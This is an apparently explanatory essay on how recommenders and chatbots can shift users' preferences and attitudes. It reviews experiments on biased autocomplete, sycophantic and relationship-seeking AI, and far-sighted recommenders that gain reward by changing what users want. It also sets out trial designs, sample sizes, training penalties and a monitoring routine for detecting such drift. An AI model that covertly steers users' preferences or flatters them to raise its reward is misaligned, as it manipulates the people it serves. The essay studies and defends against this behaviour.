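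A system can also influence preferences without such an incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a narrower definition than Carroll and colleagues, under which a system has an incentive to control preferences only if changing them is a means to a higher reward. A policy that looks one round ahead has no such incentive with the calm user. It shows outrage because 0.7 is more than 0.6, and the change in the user's preferences is a side effect. In the paper's simulation, where people become more interested in whatever they see, even random recommendations shifted preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) found that a short-sighted recommender moved simulated users in the same direction as a far-sighted one, though less strongly.

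Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if preferences are stable. Farquhar and colleagues call preferences stable if actions that don't aim to change them are unlikely to change them for the worse. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. But they consider stability hard to prove, and a single harmful side effect disproves it.

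## Testing for and limiting preference change caused by the system

Recent experiments make it harder to assume that political beliefs are stable. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had people write short essays with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments.

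In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Those who received suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about one of four other issues. Only those given the biased tool changed their minds. Warning them about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference.

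The researchers introduced the bias deliberately, but a model with an accidental bias could produce the same text. The experiments used the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and measured only short-term effects.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates instead of picking one. Participants received AI search results for or against it, in a neutral or a flattering tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both, so the result may not apply to issues on which people have firm views.

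### Attitudes, wants and ratings

Neither experiment measured preferences among chatbot responses, which are what a reward model learns. Opinions on voting differ from those preferences, and ratings of an assistant differ from both, since they can fall simply because the novelty has worn off.

The month-long experiment in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a collaboration with OpenAI, comes closer to measuring what people want. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned the topic, and asked before and after whether participants would choose an AI for discussing personal issues:

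| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before | Would choose an AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

All three groups used ChatGPT for the same length of time, so familiarity with it can't explain why only two of them changed. However, the groups already differed at the start, and chance would rarely produce a gap as wide as 31.6% against 20.2% with about 330 people in each. The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who kept up daily personal conversations may have been unusually open to AI from the beginning. The researchers adjusted for people's first answers, but that can't fully correct for who dropped out.

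The style of a system's responses can also affect preferences. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants used an AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Compared with the neutral AI, the affirming one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask an AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends or family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. People who used the affirming AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with others as before.

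These effects are small, but people tend to choose the AI that causes them. When 500 other participants tried all three versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one. A reward model trained on such choices would give higher scores to the affirming style, which also makes people more inclined to turn to AI.

Falling ratings don't show that a system has lost its influence on users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults. They adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had used these versions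 ended the month 5.8 points keener on seeking AI companionship in future.

### Why the tracker's log can't identify the cause

Suppose a tracker moves its weight from the "short" expert to the "long" one in March. The user's exams may have begun, or the user may have got used to longer answers that the policy has given since February. The update depends only on the probabilities the experts assigned to the user's picks, so if the picks and those probabilities are the same in both cases, the weights are too.

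A record of what the policy showed is limited evidence that the policy changed a user's preferences, because the policy also reacts to the user. For example, a student's first exam questions may prompt longer answers, which then come before the measured change in preference without having caused it. Adding more users doesn't solve this, because ten thousand users who switch in the same month may all have exams then, as well as using the same policy.

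Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, show that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. They had 992 people ask a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days, with or without personalisation. Several perceptions of the AI, including how close people felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, not personalisation. A developer who had tested only the personalised version could easily have attributed these changes to personalisation. But every group talked to an AI, so the design can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions every day.

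### Designs that can identify it

The most direct test is to give a randomly chosen group of users a neutral policy, such as a fixed language model that developers don't tune on the tracker's scores, and compare their preferences with those of the other users. Outside events affect both groups alike, so a difference that chance can't explain must come from the policy.

The result depends on what the neutral group does. A group without AI shows the effect of using the product at all, while a group with a neutral AI shows the effect of one policy compared with another. It can also help to give the neutral group a different daily activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people used a chatbot or played word games every day for 21 days. In a follow-up survey of 65 people from each group, 14 chatbot users and 40 game players had continued after the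 study ended. Without the word-game group, those 14 might have seemed like evidence that chatbots are unusually habit-forming.

Both groups must also answer the same test comparisons. Otherwise a policy that offers only short answers would seem to cause fewer switches, because its tracker can't detect a new taste for long ones. Showing everyone the same small set of response pairs at fixed intervals avoids this.

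Measuring preferences outside the product is better still, because the assistant can't influence the answer there. In the first study of *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 124 people judged moral dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with one of two differently programmed language models, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The last round tested whether any effect lasted beyond the conversation. Behaviour can supplement these answers. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did.

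If the developer can't withhold a new policy for long, a staggered roll-out is the next best option. Suppose three randomly chosen groups receive it in weeks 0, 4 and 8. An election in week 6 would affect all three at once. A policy effect that takes two weeks to develop would instead appear in weeks 2, 6 and 10. Once the last group has started, no untreated users remain, so this design can miss effects that take months. It also underestimates the effect if users in different groups influence each other.

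### How many users a test needs

Suppose 20% of the neutral group change their preference on the test pairs over three months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a different rate in the exposed group, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

users, where p and q are the two rates. The measurement isn't perfect either. In the last column, it catches 80% of real changes but also reports a change for 10% of the users whose preferences stayed the same:

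| Share of exposed users who change | Users per group, perfect measurement | Users per group, imperfect measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 6,500 | 14,900 |
| 25% | 1,090 | 2,450 |
| 30% | 290 | 635 |

False switches occur in both groups and make the difference between them harder to detect. In the middle row, false switches and missed changes together shrink a gap of 5 points to 3.5, which more than doubles the number of users needed. Giving each user more test pairs may therefore be cheaper than recruiting more users.

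A developer with a million users can use groups of unequal size. If nearly everyone else serves as the exposed group, a neutral group of about 1,170 is enough for the middle row, even with imperfect measurement. Dropout raises the number of people needed at the start. If only 39% of people reached the analysis, as in the ChatGPT study, the developer would have to enrol about 6,300 per group to finish with 2,450. If the policy itself causes some people to leave, a larger sample doesn't remove the bias, so the developer should try to survey everyone originally assigned, including those who stopped using the product.

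A null result needs the same care. Even with 1,090 users per group and perfect measurement, an observed difference of zero would be compatible with a true difference of up to 3.4 points either way. The length of a study also limits what a null result can show. A five-week experiment in 2024 found no measurable rise in self-reported dependency on AI, but its researchers thought the longer-term effect was still unknown. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that they returned to the same people a year later to study what predicts problematic use.

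The calculation counts users rather than switches, because repeated switches by one person aren't independent observations. The developer should also compare the direction of change. If 20% of each group changes, but neutral users move both ways while exposed users all move towards longer answers, the policy has influenced the exposed users without altering the frequency of change. A lower frequency among exposed users than neutral users is also a warning sign, since the policy may be sustaining preferences that people would otherwise have dropped.

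### Penalising departures from natural change

If a test finds induced drift, the developer can try to train the policy not to cause it. In their 2022 work, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to predict how users' preferences would develop under different recommender systems. They then rewarded a recommender for engagement under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, the user's initial ones, and those the user would have developed "naturally". They approximated natural development with the preferences that formed under random recommendations.

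They tested this on simulated users. With full knowledge of how those users behave, total engagement came to:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

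Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender had the highest engagement, but it showed users things they would not have wanted under their initial or natural preferences. The penalty cut that engagement by 30% and largely fixed the problem. Training against the learned model of users, which is all a real developer would have, worked nearly as well.

These results depend on the simulation. Carroll and colleagues designed it so that a recommender would gain from shifting preferences, and they assumed a known formula for how users choose. When they used the learned model to evaluate the unpenalised far-sighted recommender, it looked safer than it was, with a combined score of 8.9 instead of 6.3. The natural baseline is also hard to transfer to a chatbot, because nobody would use one that gave random responses. A neutral group is a better baseline, since it shows how real people's preferences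 develop without the tuned policy.

The penalty discourages changes for the better as well as for the worse. Carroll and colleagues identified the same weakness in the natural shifts reward in 2024.

### Leaving the user's preferences out of the objective

Farquhar and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2022, called path-specific objectives. These count the reward an action brings, except for any reward that comes from changing a "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's preferences.

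They illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay put whatever the agent does, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

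A reward model can score each response by the preferences the user would have had under some default policy. The simplest version freezes the user's current preferences during training, so the policy gets no extra reward for turning the user from the previous section into someone who loves outrage. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, three versions of the method slowed preference drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

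But they only slowed it. The method removes the incentive to change people but not the side effects, so the calm user from the previous section would still see outrage.

The calculation is also difficult over more than one step. A long answer today changes tomorrow's conversation, which affects both the user's preferences and the reward. The developer would have to observe a user who had that conversation but kept the preferences of someone who hadn't. No experiment can produce such a user, so the estimate depends on a simulation or on assumptions that the developer can't fully test.

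### Shorter horizons and slower updates

Shorter horizons rule out some kinds of influence, but they favour whatever is most appealing at first, as with clickbait. The relationship-seeking AI had its biggest lead in the first session, so a developer who compares single sessions would pick it when its appeal is most misleading. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted.

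A developer can instead keep the tracker up to date but let the policy adopt the tracker's new weights only after a delay. This weakens the policy's incentive to change the user's preferences but doesn't remove it. With a delay of L rounds, converting the user who would come to love outrage is worthwhile only if the policy plans more than 2(L + 1) rounds ahead. A delay of 100 rounds therefore protects against policies that plan up to 202 rounds ahead.

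The delay applies equally to genuine changes. The user in the earlier planning example made 57 comparisons between one preference change and the next, so a delay that long would leave the policy one preference behind nearly all the time. Delays make more sense for preferences that rarely change, or where a wrong change would do lasting harm.

### Asking users to endorse a change

A system could ask, "You seem to prefer longer answers now. Should I make that the default?" This is a good way to catch the tracker's mistakes, since a user who picked three long answers by chance can say no.

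Users' agreement is a poor test of influence. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will happily endorse seeing more conspiracy theories. People are also bad at noticing what has influenced them. Dolan reports that most participants who saw the biased autocomplete suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and that most firmly denied the tool had affected their thinking.

Asking people in advance avoids this problem, but they may later want something that conflicts with their earlier answer. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Following her earlier instruction may protect her from a moment of weakness, or it may hold her to a goal she has sensibly given up. A record of both requests shows that they conflict, but someone still has to decide which one the assistant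 should follow.

The developer can also show the change to people in the neutral group and ask whether they would want it for themselves. These people haven't been through the process that produced the change, so their approval carries more weight than the approval of those who have. But they may lack the experience that would make the change attractive, so their disapproval isn't decisive.

### A monitoring routine

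A useful log covers the responses the policy might have shown as well as those it did show. For each comparison, the developer should record the date, the policy version, the user's experimental group, the responses shown and their probability of selection, the user's choice, and the tracker's weights before and after. Answers to the fixed test pairs should be kept in a separate file and never used for training, because a policy tuned on them could look harmless on the test while still changing preferences elsewhere. Personal events and requests that the user mentions are also worth recording, with the user's consent.

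Any of the following should trigger a review:

- The exposed and neutral groups differ on the test pairs by more than a margin fixed beforehand.
- Choices become easier to predict in the exposed group but not in the neutral one.
- People turn to the assistant more often while rating it as less enjoyable or less helpful.
- Exposed users change their views on politics, health or relationships, or come to rely on the assistant more, by even a small amount relative to the neutral group.

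The developer should decide in advance how often to check, since every check is another chance of a false alarm. During a review, the tracker can keep updating, but the policy stays on the last approved weights. Moving a random half of the exposed users to the neutral policy then shows whether the effect fades. Waiting may be enough if the effect fades, but otherwise the developer has caused a lasting change and should stop exposing new users to the policy.

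Users should decide about their own explicit requests, so someone who asks for longer answers should get them, whatever caused that preference. When the tracker infers a change in preferences about matters such as length or format, it can act by itself if the user can easily undo the result. Changes on the trigger list need a reviewer who can withdraw a policy and whose targets don't depend on engagement.

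That reviewer can estimate the policy's effect on a group, but no test can identify which individuals changed because of it. If 25% of exposed users changed and 20% of neutral users did, and exposure never prevented a change, then about one in five of the exposed users who changed did so because of the policy. Refusing to follow the new preference would therefore override four people for every one it protected. It is usually better to replace the policy that caused the drift and keep respecting what its users now ask for.
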